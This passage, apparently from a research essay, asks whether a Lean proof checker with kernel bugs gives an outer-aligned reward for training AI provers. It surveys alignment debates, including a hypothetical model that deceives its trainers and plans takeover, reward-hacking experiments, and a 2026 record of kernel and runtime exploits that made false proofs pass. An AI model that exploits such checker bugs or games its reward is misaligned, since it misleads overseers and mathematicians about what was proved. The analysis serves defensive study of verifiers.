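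Proof validity raises a different difficulty, because a developer who trains a prover rarely writes down the rules of the logic. They intend to reward whatever Lean's logic allows, so they take the specification from Lean's developers. The ideal checker is then only as well defined as Lean's logic.

### Whether Lean has a specification apart from its kernel

One complaint from within the Lean community is that nobody has fully written down Lean's type theory, so it is implicitly defined as whatever the kernel accepts. If this were wholly true, the ideal checker would be the same as the implemented one. The kernel couldn't have a bug that made it accept something the logic doesn't allow, because there would be no separate logic to violate.

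Lean's documentation shows that its developers intend a logic separate from the kernel, but not that anyone has written that logic out. *The Type System*, a chapter of the Lean reference manual, defines well-typed terms by "the rules of Lean's type theory" and doesn't mention the kernel. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the kernel as "an implementation of Lean's logic in software".

Mario Carneiro did much of that work. In April 2019, he announced in *Type theory of Lean* (Carneiro, 2019) that he had delivered a master's thesis on the subject. In *Lean4Lean*, he restates the core of the theory as 13 rules for when two terms are equal and have a given type. One rule covers applying a function to an argument. For proofs, it means that applying a proof of "A implies B" to a proof of A gives a proof of B.

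These rules are precise enough to show that the kernel was wrong. While trying to prove that a checker follows them, Carneiro found that an expression nested about 16.8 million layers deep could overflow a stored number. The overflow made Lean treat an expression containing a variable as if it had none, so it could accept two levels of its type hierarchy as equal when the rules keep them apart. If the logic were defined as whatever the kernel accepts, that equality would be a theorem rather than a bug.

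The kernel also rejects some terms that the rules allow. Carneiro attributes this to undecidability results in his thesis, which mean that no program can always decide whether two terms are equal. So even a kernel without bugs would differ slightly from the ideal checker. This is a much smaller problem for a reward, since a prover whose valid proof is rejected this way can often spell it out in more steps.

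The complaint is closer to the truth for newer parts of Lean. Lean 0.1 came out in June 2014, almost five years before the thesis, which describes an older version than the one in use now. Lean 4 added kernel features for speed, and Carneiro writes that his earlier soundness proof is "no longer directly applicable" as a result. He also reports an error in the thesis's proof that a term has essentially only one type. He still believes the claim, and soundness doesn't depend on it, but he needs some form of it to prove the checker correct.

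The largest gap concerns inductive types, which a user defines by listing the ways to build their members. The natural numbers, for example, consist of zero and the successor of any natural number. The kernel generates a principle for reasoning about the type from this list, which for the natural numbers is ordinary induction. A nested inductive type uses itself inside another type, like a tree in which each node holds a list of trees.

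Carneiro's thesis fully describes what the kernel should generate for a single inductive type. That was enough for Lean 3, which translated nested types into single ones before they reached the kernel. Lean 4 handles nested types in the kernel, and *Lean4Lean* calls the missing theory of what inductive declarations should add "a known gap". Written accounts of nested types describe the kernel's procedure without defining what would count as an error. *The Secret Life of Inductive Types*, for instance, explains that the kernel temporarily transforms them into mutual types, meaning several types that refer to one another. The gap matters in practice, since one of the kernel bugs of 2026 involved nested types.

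Independent checkers help less than one might expect. Carneiro's checker closely follows the C++ kernel and reproduces most of its quirks, so agreement between the two may show only that he copied the kernel faithfully. He also says he seeks to validate Lean's behavior "as it exists", so if his rules and the kernel disagreed about something harmless, he might well change the rules.

Still, people can reject some results without a complete set of rules. A kernel that accepts a proof of False is wrong under any rules for nested types. The Lean Kernel Arena, a site that compares checkers, applies shared tests of this general kind. Its *sonanoda* page reports that an experimental checker rejected all 49 submissions it should reject and accepted 100 of the 102 it should accept.

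Such tests give only a partial specification, because they wouldn't settle a case in which the kernel accepted too much without accepting a contradiction. For example, standard set theory can neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets. If an odd nested type let a prover derive it, no proof of False would follow, and somebody would have to decide whether Lean's logic was meant to allow the derivation.

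A written specification also comes with conditions of use. The C++ kernel has fast built-in arithmetic, and it doesn't check that a file defines addition in the usual way. Carneiro calls this "technically unsound", but adds that exploiting it would require replacing Lean's prelude, the file of basic definitions that everything else imports, which is not a supported configuration. Lean's developers can fairly rule that out. If a training program lets the prover replace the prelude anyway, its designers have made the mistake of using the kernel outside its specification.

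Another feature, `reduceBool`, has the kernel compile a definition, run it and accept the result. Since users can make the compiled code differ from the definition, Carneiro describes the general feature as "unsound by design", and Mathlib avoids it. A false theorem proved this way looks much like one proved through the overflow bug and would earn the same reward, but it doesn't result from a coding error by Lean's developers. If the designers of a training program knowingly reward proofs that use `reduceBool`, the fault is in their specification, and the reward is misaligned even on the reading in which kernel bugs don't count as misalignment.

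## The view that a reward should not be judged alone

If a training program rewards proofs that use `reduceBool`, the developer fixes this by no longer rewarding them, whether the fault lies in the specification or the implementation. Some alignment researchers, including Rohin Shah, lead author of *Goal Misgeneralization*, think this is typical and that sorting failures into outer and inner adds little. Alex Turner goes further and argues that a reward doesn't need to express what its designers want.

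### Shah's quiz

Shah put two scenarios to more than ten full-time alignment researchers. In both, a model like the one in *Goal Misgeneralization* gets a reward whenever programmers merge its pull requests, and the programmers never misjudge a pull request during training.

- In Scenario 1, the released model builds farms where humans must spend all day merging pull requests that only add useless print statements.
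- Scenario 2 adds that the model knew it was in training. It wrote useful pull requests to trick people into trusting it, and was already planning to take over the world and build the farms.

A majority thought Scenario 1 was outer misalignment, and almost everyone thought Scenario 2 was inner misalignment. But Scenario 2 is just Scenario 1 with more information. If the extra information makes the failure clearly inner, someone without it should say at most that the failure is ambiguous.

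The answers aren't quite contradictory. One commenter thought Scenario 1 was ambiguous but much more likely to be an outer failure, because he found the story in Scenario 2 improbable. Shah replied that he would be surprised if more than one person in his survey had reasoned that way. He suspects that people say "outer" when a description focuses on the training process and "inner" when it focuses on the model's thoughts, although most failures involve both. His respondents quickly changed their minds after discussing the scenarios, so the quiz is stronger evidence that the terms are misleading than that they are meaningless.

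Shah accepts that one can define the terms consistently, for example by whether the feedback in training was good. But he objects that each definition needs a further choice, which often decides whether a failure counts as inner or outer. If good feedback means rewarding good outputs, both failures are inner. If the model must also have chosen those outputs for good reasons, Scenario 2 becomes an outer failure, because the programmers rewarded work that was meant to deceive them.

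Shah concludes that the distinction between outer and inner alignment is useful only for structuring a plan. His example has three steps: decide what counts as good feedback, build a process that provides it, then look for new situations in which the model would act badly and fix those. Hubinger's overview uses the terms in roughly this way. One of its proposals trains a model on a reward learned from human feedback, within the area where that reward is reliable. Hubinger first asks whether the feedback would keep the learned reward correct there, and then whether a person with transparency tools could prevent deception. Shah would replace the words "outer" and "inner" with "feedback quality" and "data distribution", even in a plan.

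### Turner's chisel

Turner (2022), in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, criticizes the strategy of writing a loss that captures what the developers want to a very high degree, then training on it, aiming for a model that cares only about optimizing that loss. Turner calls writing such a loss "robust grading".

Suppose the strategy works and the developers wanted diamonds. The model now chooses plans by how highly the grader will rate them rather than by how many diamonds they will produce, so it will search for plans that fool the grader into giving a higher rating. The developers have therefore trained a model to exploit the grader, and they have to defend the grader against it. Turner is 95% confident that plans that fool the grader exist, because there are exponentially many possible plans, the model searching them is superintelligent,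 and real-world tasks have no precise criteria for success.

In training, the loss determines how the network's weights change, and Turner thinks the mistake is to treat it as a statement of the model's goal. He compares the loss to a chisel: "your chisel doesn't also have to look like the statue". A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws. The trainer doesn't value lifted paws for their own sake, but the treats help teach the dog to stand.

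A loss with a terrible optimum could therefore produce a good model if the updates the model receives build the right habits. Turner cares most about updates early and midway through training. He argues that once a model is superintelligent, it could block any update that conflicted with its goals, so the loss would hardly matter.

He also appeals to human psychology. The brain's reward circuitry shapes people's values, but a soldier who throws himself on a grenade isn't trying to maximize reward. A woman who could stimulate her own brain through an electrode came closer to maximizing it, and she spent whole days pressing the button while neglecting her family and hygiene. Human values thus arose from a reward that nobody should want maximized. Turner treats this as only about one bit of evidence against the outer/inner approach, enough to double the odds against it.

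One reviewer of the essay accepted the account of training but concluded that if the loss doesn't determine the model's goal, developers have even less control over what they get. Turner says the main unsolved problem is predicting which values a given series of rewards will produce. Giving up on a safe optimum spares developers a task that looks impossible, but their task will still be very hard until someone can make those predictions.

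### Advice for a team training a prover

Neither argument is about proof checkers, but one can work out roughly what each would recommend.

If the team knows about a bug, Shah and Turner would presumably both say to fix it. For Shah, it is a problem of feedback quality. Turner agrees that, all else equal, developers should reward good behavior and penalize bad behavior, because a reward strengthens whatever computation led to it. He might consider the fix less urgent if the prover is unlikely to reach the bug during training. The overflow that Carneiro found may be such a case, because triggering it takes an enormously nested expression.

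Looking for an unknown bug falls under the third step of Shah's plan, the search for situations in which the model would act badly. He also suggests asking what the model knows that its overseers don't, which could include a kernel bug that the prover has found and the kernel's programmers have missed. The team could have the prover attack the checker before the main training run, and compare the results of several kernels. Turner would advise against waiting for a guarantee that no exploit exists. He would monitor the habits that the rewards reinforce, including any habit of looking for bugs while writing valid proofs.

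This view seems to understate the risk from unknown bugs. A prover can learn to exploit one without caring about its score, since training reinforces even an accidental exploit on a false statement. This follows from Turner's own account of training, so even on his view, the checker has to withstand whatever the prover is likely to submit during the run, though not every possible submission.

Shah's first step requires the team to decide whether a valid proof of a vacuous statement is a good output, and they can't determine this by studying the checker. Turner would ask what the reward teaches. Rewarding the prover for noticing that n < 3 conflicts with n > 5 may teach it to compare hypotheses, which is useful in proofs by contradiction. If the training set has many vacuous statements, the prover might also learn to look for a contradiction before trying anything else. The team could test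 this by training one prover with the vacuous statements and one without, then comparing them on faithful statements.

The comparison with a chisel is limited because mathematicians keep using the checker after training to decide which theorems to believe, whereas a sculptor can throw the chisel away once the statue is finished. A vacuous theorem or an exploit that the checker accepts can mislead mathematicians regardless of how the prover came to produce it.

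### Are programmatic rewards the clear case?

Shah makes an exception for rewards that a program computes. The pull requests trouble him because nobody knows what rewards the programmers would have given in situations that never came up. He says this isn't a problem for simple examples like CoinRun, a video game that rewards an agent for reaching a coin, because people agree on what the reward would have been. Turner makes a similar exception for chess. A program can tell exactly who has won, so he would simply reward the network for winning.

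The proof checker example mostly supports them. If a released prover submits its first kernel exploit, anyone can confirm that the training checker would have rewarded it, even if the prover had found the exploit during training and held it back. People who classify the failure by what the checker would have rewarded will give the same answer whether or not they know this, unlike the researchers in the quiz.

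People who hold this view first have to agree whether the reward is the code or the rule that the code is supposed to follow. If it is the code, they also have to choose a version, because fixing a bug in Lean between training and release would make it return 0 for some inputs where it used to return 1.

In *Four usages of loss in AI*, Turner distinguishes physical loss, the computation that a machine carries out, from mathematical loss, the idealized function about which people can prove theorems. The implemented checker corresponds to the first and the ideal checker to the second. He would keep both terms but stop saying that a loss "represents" a goal. In the comments, he suggests saying instead that a reward function rewards bad behavior in situations A, B and C. For a prover, this would be a list of the exploits and faulty statements that earned points. A team could use the list without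 first agreeing on a definition of outer alignment.

Turner also argues that no physical reward can be outer aligned in the most literal sense. If a machine outputs a high number when things go well, an agent with enough control over the world can raise the number further by tampering with the machine. The argument is weaker for a proof checker. If the prover has a valid proof, tampering would only match that proof's score, as a kernel exploit would, unless the prover could overwrite its score with a number larger than 1. A prover that can only send text into a secure sandbox could not tamper with the score.

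### The case for studying the reward by itself

When Hubinger proposed his definition in 2020, he conceded that a model's safety also depends on its architecture and the rest of its training. He said that developers who have already chosen a training scheme can call a loss aligned if the scheme produces aligned models with it. He also studied losses in isolation because they carry over to new methods as machine learning improves. For example, "train an image classifier" remained a usable objective for years, whereas "train a straightforward CNN", an early kind of image network, soon gave way to better architectures.

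Provers fit this pattern well. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and AlphaProof were trained by different methods, but all three learned from whether Lean accepted their proofs. A bug in Lean can therefore affect many provers, and fixing it can help them all. That is a good reason to audit the checker separately from any particular model, but a weaker reason to label the reward "aligned" or "misaligned", since an audit can list faults without an overall judgment.

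A commenter on Turner's post about loss gave two more reasons to ask whether bad behavior would get a high loss. Given enough time, training tends to correct behavior that gets a high loss, and models selected for a low loss in many environments will probably get a low loss in others too. The commenter works at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for training strategies with no plausible route to disaster. Training could plausibly produce a model that reasons about how to get a low loss, so ARC can't ignore what such a model would do. Turner may be right that most provers won't reason this way, but a developer who wants a guarantee has to consider any that might.

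A commenter on *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* takes a middle position, defining outer alignment relative to a particular AI. The reward only has to lead to good enough outcomes when that AI maximizes it as well as it can, not under unlimited optimization. On this definition, a checker with an obscure bug may be adequate for a weak prover but not for a strong one.

This standard resembles the feedback test, but it depends on what the prover could do rather than what it has done. If the prover could find the bug, the checker is inadequate even if the prover hasn't found it yet. Developers can estimate this before training by rewarding the prover for finding exploits, though a failed search proves little if the prover improves later. For a team with a deadline, this standard is probably more useful than Hubinger's, which covers every possible submission.

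### Training on verifiable rewards in 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments show that a better reward doesn't always produce a better model. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, training reinforced only honest answers, yet models cheated more than they did after ordinary training. Turner counts this as a success for his view. A commenter pointed out that the experiment shows only that training on written reasoning makes similar reasoning more likely, whereas Turner's original claim is about computations inside the network. An update could make the same text more likely by strengthening a different computation from the one that first produced it.

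*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (2026) reports the opposite effect, in which a flawed reward did less harm than usual. The model answers under a prompt that discourages misbehavior, and the training program then treats its answers as responses to a prompt that permits it. This kept models from learning to special-case their code to pass incorrect tests, or to overwrite the functions that evaluated them.

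For a prover, the first prompt might forbid exploits and the second might allow anything the checker accepts. The checker would still reward every exploit, so whether it is outer aligned under Hubinger's definition wouldn't change, even if the trained prover exploited less. The abstract doesn't mention theorem proving, so this application is a guess. A reader commenting on the forum version of *Recontextualization* noted that in one reinforcement learning experiment, the method lowered both the training reward and the true reward compared with standard training. The researchers agreed, but said that it still allowed more learning than a penalty strong enough to prevent the gaming.

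Hubinger has become more critical of his own terms. Turner quotes him as saying that the "biggest mistake" in them was the presumption that developers should find an aligned loss and then a model that optimizes it. Yet Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) still divides alignment into outer and inner problems. Outer alignment now means overseeing systems smarter than their overseers, which is hard without ground truth. Inner alignment means making sure that models don't generalize in misaligned ways.

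By this account, a proof checker avoids much of the outer alignment problem. A sound kernel can check a proof that no human understands, however capable the prover is. But it provides no ground truth about whether the formal statement is faithful.

Hubinger classes the broader effects of reward hacking as inner alignment problems. He reports that models have become broadly misaligned after hacking rewards in training. If a checker rewarded exploits and the prover then began to deceive people in unrelated tasks, fixing the checker's kernel would remove the faulty reward but might not undo the deception. The developer would also have to test the prover outside mathematics. In this case, the division between outer and inner alignment is useful as a list of separate jobs, which is a use Shah allows.

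Hubinger worries most about long training on tasks that involve influencing the world, such as running a business. He expects such training to favor models with long-term goals, which may then behave well only to protect those goals. Once a model does this, outcome-based rewards no longer put pressure on its goals. Proving one theorem at a time is very different from running a business, but a perfect checker would have the same limitation, because a prover with bad long-term goals could submit the same valid proofs as one without them.

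## Is a kernel bug part of the reward? The record of checker bugs in 2026

Developers train provers on a particular version of Lean running on a particular machine, not on a perfect checker. A kernel bug counts as part of the reward only if "the reward" means that program rather than the rule the program should follow. The record of real bugs helps decide which meaning is better. If kernel bugs are rare accidents that programmers can remove, the ideal checker is a fair description of the reward, just as it is fair to say that a calculator adds numbers even if one model once had a faulty chip. If there is always another bug, the implemented checker is the better description, because a strong enough prover can earn reward for proofs that the ideal checker would reject.

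When hardly any submission triggers a bug, its rarity matters a great deal in a training run, which has a limited number of submissions. It doesn't matter for an optimal policy, which needs only one submission that works. To justify describing the optimum as if the checker were ideal, one would have to show that no usable bug is left, which is much harder than showing that few people have ever encountered one.

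### A quiet record, then eight bugs in eight weeks

For many years, there was little evidence against treating a proof checker as ideal. Joachim Breitner, who helps develop Lean, recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that people found very few bugs affecting its soundness. He thinks two things changed in 2026: AI models became very good at finding bugs, and some people began to wonder whether an agent asked for a proof might look for a bug instead. He has not yet seen an agent do this without being asked.

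A search in March 2026 using Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, found seven proofs of False in Rocq, an older proof assistant with a logic similar to Lean's. It found none in Lean's official kernel, but it did find bugs in independent kernels for Lean. Lawrence Paulson, a co-creator of the proof assistant Isabelle, notes in the Machine Logic post *Why is it all in the kernel?* that soundness bugs have appeared in Isabelle and many other systems, and that for all he knows "a new and monstrous bug will be discovered tomorrow".

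Between 22 July and 14 September 2026, Lean's developers released fixes for eight bugs that their notes class as soundness bugs. Version 4.32.1 fixed one that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Lean lets users mark a definition as opaque, which hides its body from later proofs. The kernel failed to check that the body of such a definition was complete, and according to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-72711*, an attacker could use this to introduce an opaque constant of type False. The attacker's code had to run in the same process as the kernel. Lean (2026) points out that such code already has more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted, so the bug opened no new line of attack.

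A more serious case followed on 25 July, when Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance and without any `sorry`. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Kumar's proof passed both Lean's official kernel and nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported the bug (number 14576).

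In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), explains how one proof could get past two kernels. The official kernel's bug was in how it handled nested inductive types, for which it generates a temporary auxiliary type. If none of the original type's fields used a parameter, the auxiliary type omitted that parameter, and the kernel never checked the term the submission supplied for it. An ill-typed term there could lead to a proof of False.

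nanoda did check that position. However, versions more than about a week old had a bug of their own, in how they handled projections, which are terms that extract a field from a structure. Kumar's proof placed in the unchecked position a term that the old nanoda wrongly accepted. The official kernel never looked at the bad term, and nanoda looked at it and let it through.

Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, which was fixed a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report.

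Both sides of the disagreement can use this case. The bug was very easy to remove: Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour after Gopinathan's report, and de Moura calls it "an implementation bug, not a hole in Lean's meta-theory". But Lean (2026) also concedes that the exploit worked even through comparator, the tool Lean's manual recommends for hostile submissions, so a developer who followed the official advice would still have rewarded a proof of False.

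Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then examined the kernel with an AI specialized in cybersecurity and found more mistakes, which led to six fixes. In the notes on version 4.33.0, Lean (2026) classes three as soundness bugs, one as a possible soundness issue and two as neither. Only one of the six problems affected comparator users. nanoda caught every mistake in this batch.

### Three more routes to False

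The bugs Selsam later found with OpenAI's internal models were harder to dismiss. Lean version 4.34.0 blocked three more ways to prove False, all of which needed a deliberately constructed input (Lean, 2026).

One bug came from a shortcut in how the kernel checks whether two terms are equal. The kernel's test never accepts different terms as equal, but it sometimes fails to recognize equal ones. To save time, the kernel grouped terms it had found equal. After accepting that A equals B and that B equals C, it treated A and C as equal without testing them.

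A and C are equal, but the kernel's result for them now depended on which checks it had run earlier. A crafted input used this to make the kernel generate a reasoning principle whose type did not match its computation rule, which made False provable. An OpenAI agent built two different exploits from the bug, and nanoda rejected both.

Another bug let users extract data from proofs. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so a user who could extract data from them could store 0 in one and 1 in the other, and derive 0 = 1. The kernel guards against this by checking whether a term's type is a proposition. When it couldn't determine the answer, it returned "no" instead of rejecting the term, and so skipped the guard. This time nanoda accepted the bogus proof too. Lean's developers believe that lean4lean, Carneiro's checker written in Lean, does not have the bug.

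The remaining route exploited Lean's runtime, the software that manages memory while a Lean program runs. The runtime counts the references to each object and frees the object when the count reaches zero. The count was a 32-bit number, so on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could create enough references to overflow it. The attacker could then make the runtime free an object that was still in use, and use that error to get a proof of False accepted. This could happen even if the kernel's code implemented the logic correctly. Kernels that don't use Lean's runtime were unaffected.

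The same release requires a recent version of GMP, a library for arithmetic on large numbers, because bugs in older versions can make Lean unsound in corner cases. So the implemented checker includes code that Lean's developers didn't write.

Five days before this release, the security firm Trail of Bits published another example from the runtime, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). It shows Lean's editor displaying blue check marks, which normally mean that the kernel has accepted a proof, next to a nonsensical proof of the theorem. The error was in a low-level function for cutting strings, and Trail of Bits found it while using GPT-5.6 to try out a new method of code review. The firm stresses that this is not a soundness bug in the kernel, but a training program that reads its verdict from the same software would still reward the nonsensical proof.

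Looking back in December, Breitner describes a short spike of bugs in Lean's kernel, other Lean checkers and other proof assistants. One would expect a short spike if a new method were uncovering a limited stock of old mistakes. On this reading, the ideal checker describes real checkers more accurately every month.

But the number of known bugs depends on how hard people look and what tools they use. The March search found nothing in the official kernel, but by September other searches had found several ways to prove False. The kernel can't have got much worse in six months, so more likely the tools improved or people used them more persistently. Finding no bugs this autumn would be similarly weak evidence about what next year's models will find. The reference-counting bug also suggests that there are more bugs than the kernel's few thousand lines of logic would imply, because the runtime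 and its libraries contribute bugs too.

### What comparator and other kernels leave open

The simplest defense against a file with a faked proof is to replay its compiled contents through the kernel, as the tool lean4checker does. Another tool, SafeVerify, also compares the compiled submission with a reference file. One Lean user got past both with a malformed number that was neither greater than 9,223,372,036,854,775,807 nor less than or equal to it. He derived Fermat's Last Theorem from this contradiction, and the list of axioms used contained only a single, standard one.

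Comparator is stricter because it builds the submission in a sandbox and runs the kernel outside it. A configuration file lists the theorems to check and the axioms to allow. According to the copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, comparator requires a working sandbox, a correct kernel, and that the user has not compiled the submission beforehand, because code in the submission could have altered the trusted file that contains the statement.

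The proof passes from the sandbox to the kernel as an exported file, which lists declarations and terms and contains no executable code. This stops any exploit that depends on running hostile code beside the kernel, including Hulin's. It doesn't stop an exploit that consists of a bad term, as in the Collatz bug, because the export preserves the term.

Kumar's exploit in the Collatz case needed metaprogramming, meaning Lean code that runs while Lean processes a file. It had to send a declaration directly to the kernel because Lean's frontend would have caught the bad argument. De Moura still opposes banning metaprogramming, because an attacker could also write compiled files directly or modify memory, and a kernel is supposed to reject bad terms whatever their origin.

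He is right about soundness, which has to hold for every input, but a training program can restrict the inputs it accepts. If it accepts only ordinary tactic proofs and compiles them itself, the prover cannot use exploits that need metaprogramming, just as a prover barred from using `apply?` could not exploit the `apply?` bug.

Independent kernels attack the problem from another side. Suppose a program pays only if all of k kernels accept a submission. The reward is then the product of the separate verdicts,

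R(s, p) = R₁(s, p) × R₂(s, p) × … × R_k(s, p),

so an exploit has to be something that every kernel wrongly accepts. Adding a kernel can remove exploits but can't create one, provided that the new kernel can only veto. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives the usual argument, that a bug in one version is unlikely to be present in another.

The cases from 2026 mostly support this, and nanoda caught all of Selsam's earlier batch. They also show how the argument can fail. Kernels may share a mistake through copied code, as when lean4lean had the Collatz bug because it ported its handling of inductive types from the official kernel. Programmers can also make the same mistake separately, as may have happened with the guard on propositions, though a common origin can't be ruled out there either. And one proof can exploit unrelated mistakes in both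 kernels, as Kumar's did. An attacker who knows both kernels will look for such an overlap, so multiplying two small probabilities of a bug underestimates the risk.

Users may also leave the extra kernel, nanoda, turned off. It is optional in comparator, and the sample configuration on Reservoir, Lean's package index, disables it. After the Collatz case, Lean's developers made comparator's public website run nanoda by default and began tracking new versions of nanoda daily. A laboratory with its own installation has to turn nanoda on and track new versions itself.

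By December, Breitner had counted 36 checkers in the Lean Kernel Arena, including one in Haskell, one in C# and one in x86-64 assembly. This variety makes a shared bug less likely, but each additional kernel could also reject a valid proof because it has a bug or runs out of time or memory. When kernels disagree, a training program would normally give a reward of 0 rather than investigate, as a mathematician could.

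### Checking Fermat and Riemann

Two very large AI-written proofs show what careful checking involves when the result is for people rather than a training program. One is Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, which runs to 13 million lines. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard recounts in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that Anthropic asked him to look at it. He put the code in a sandbox, since unknown AI-generated code could in theory delete his files, and his computer soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims until he saw the code compile. Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory, and the code compiled on it.

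Compilation relies on the official kernel and runtime, so it would not have exposed the bugs described above. Checkers went beyond compilation for the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released on 20 November 2026. He found the proof with Claude's help, and it is 17 million lines of Lean.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Andrew Sutherland, 2026) records a day of checks at MIT. All 175,187 modules compiled, the main theorems used only the three standard axioms, and a replay of every module through the official kernel produced no rejections. The checker nanoda accepted the full exported proof in just under 28 minutes. con-leche, a new checker written by Breitner, also accepted the full proof, and lean4lean accepted every compiled module.

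Sutherland compiled the proof with Lean 4.33.1, one of the versions that Trail of Bits had listed as affected by the string bug. The other checks mattered because a memory error in Lean's runtime has no obvious way to affect a kernel written in Rust that reads an inert file on its own.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) announced "full confidence" in the proof. Two separate tools, comparator and a mode of con-leche, had confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly the statement in Mathlib, and several third-party checkers written in different languages had accepted the proof.

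It is hard to think of a plausible kernel exploit that would survive all the Riemann checks. But dozens of people were working on a single famous theorem, while DeepSeek-Prover-V2's training needed 8,192 verdicts per iteration, and a developer has less reason to run every available checker on each of those. The Riemann checks therefore show that people can build a checker very close to the ideal one, but not how close a typical training program comes.

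### Why a verified kernel is still not the ideal checker

Breitner thinks the real fix is a verified checker, one with a mathematical proof that it accepts only what the logic allows. If such a proof covered everything that affects the verdict, the implemented checker would match the ideal checker, or at least never give a higher reward than the ideal checker would, and the disagreement would end.

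lean4lean aims at this for Lean. The work is unfinished, and its consistency proof doesn't yet cover inductive types, which is where the Collatz bug lay. de Moura says that completing this part of the verification would have exposed the bug. That seems right, since nobody could have proved that the faulty code was correct. con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, already come with formal proofs.

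Candle, which Kumar co-authored, is a verified proof checker for higher-order logic, a simpler logic than Lean's. Unlike most such proofs, its correctness proof covers the machine code produced by a verified compiler as well as the source code. Kumar's company uses Candle, and the Collatz "disproof" was partly publicity for it. The exploit is still valid, but the publicity motive makes the episode a poor example of an AI cheating by itself.

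Even a complete verification leaves four things to trust.

- **The theory.** The proof shows that the checker follows certain written rules. Somebody still has to judge that these are the right rules and that they are consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency, so any such argument assumes something stronger. For Lean, this is the assumption about inaccessible cardinals.
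- **The proof of correctness.** lean4lean's verification is itself a Lean proof. A kernel bug could in principle let a wrong correctness proof through. Human authors would be very unlikely to hit such a bug by accident, but the concern grows if a language model writes the verification.
- **The compiler and runtime.** con-leche is a Lean program, so a proof about its source code assumes that Lean's compiler and runtime behave correctly. The reference-counting bug violated that assumption. In another case, someone who attacked a program with proofs of correctness found no errors in the proven code, but did find a heap overflow, a kind of memory error, in the Lean runtime underneath.
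- **The hardware.** In an attack known as Rowhammer, a program reads some memory cells so often that bits flip in neighboring ones. No theorem about software excludes this.

The runtime is the most realistic of these concerns. Few people expect a contradiction in Lean's logic, and a theorem prover that can only submit text is unlikely to discover a Rowhammer attack. Verifying the checker down to machine code, as Candle does, removes most of the runtime risk. Running a second checker on a different runtime removes much of it with less work.

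When the trusted part of a checker is a large C++ program, another bug is unsurprising. If someone derived False in a checker verified down to its machine code, at least one of a short list of assumptions would have to be wrong, and people could go through the list to find it. Verification therefore gives stronger support to the view that bugs are removable than any number of quick patches does.

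### A wager on Lean's defenses

In September 2026, Max von Hippel, who works on formal methods and cybersecurity, bet $256 against his co-author Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean metaprograms at the Mathlib Initiative. The loser will pay the winner's chosen charity. Von Hippel wins if all of the following happens within a year:

- Someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator.
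- At least two experienced Lean programmers spend time on it and discuss it on Zulip, the Lean community's chat forum, for example because it claims a significant result.
- The proof is flawed, either because its statement is subtly wrong or because it exploits a bug somewhere in Lean.
- It takes at least 48 hours for anyone to discover the flaw.

Both think that there are more soundness bugs to find and that some capable model will cheat. They disagree about whether the cheating would fool experts for two days.

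Von Hippel argues that companies have a financial reason to want automatically verifiable tasks for reinforcement learning, that theorem proving is the best such task, and that reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat. He adds that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its models found all of their Lean bugs on request or found some while hacking a reward. Because of his background in security, he doubts that defenders ever find every bug.

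Thomas replies that exploits are brittle and that Lean offers many ways to inspect them. If the malformed type from the Collatz exploit is written as ordinary Lean source code, the elaborator reports an error before the kernel checks anything. Trying to interact with the type in Lean's editor causes another error. An exploit would have to look normal under every such test, including tests that suspicious experts invent later. It also has to pass through the exported file, which experts can examine without running any hostile code.

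Thomas worries most about volume, because an exploit is easy to find in a short file, but a language model can produce 100 million lines. He also admits he has said little about wrong statements, which count in von Hippel's favor under the terms.

Thomas seems to have the better case on kernel exploits. The Collatz "disproof" was turned into a bug report only after three days, but von Hippel himself says that anyone who reviewed it, including Claude, could tell it was cheating. The Riemann proof fits the opening conditions almost perfectly, and von Hippel would win if somebody found a serious flaw in it before the end of the year. That is unlikely, given how many checkers have accepted the proof.

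Even if Thomas won the bet, the implemented checker could still be the right description of the reward. His defense relies on experts who become suspicious and investigate, but a training program gives the reward as soon as the checker accepts a proof, and two days later the update is long finished. Experts who expose an exploit in an hour protect mathematics from a false theorem, but the exploit's effect on the model remains unless the developer audits the accepted proofs and retrains. The tests Thomas describes would help more if developers ran them automatically before giving the reward.

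### Does hardening make the reward outer aligned?

Suppose a checker has two usable bugs, the statement set is the clean one from the worked example, and the developer's engineers fix the bugs one at a time. The definitions give very different results in this case.

| Definition | Two bugs | One bug fixed | Both fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger's, with the implemented checker | Fails | Fails | Passes |
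| Best-policy test | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Correlated proxies | Hackable | Hackable | Not hackable |
| Feedback test | Passes until the checker accepts an exploit | Passes until the checker accepts an exploit | Passes |
| Designer's intent, with the ideal checker | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Under the definitions based on an optimal policy, fixing one bug doesn't count as progress as long as the other still works on the same statements, because an exploiting prover switches to the other bug and keeps its 700 points. Only the last fix counts, and the developer can't know which fix is the last. So "outer aligned" is a poor measure of the engineers' work between July and September, most of which clearly made Lean safer to train on.

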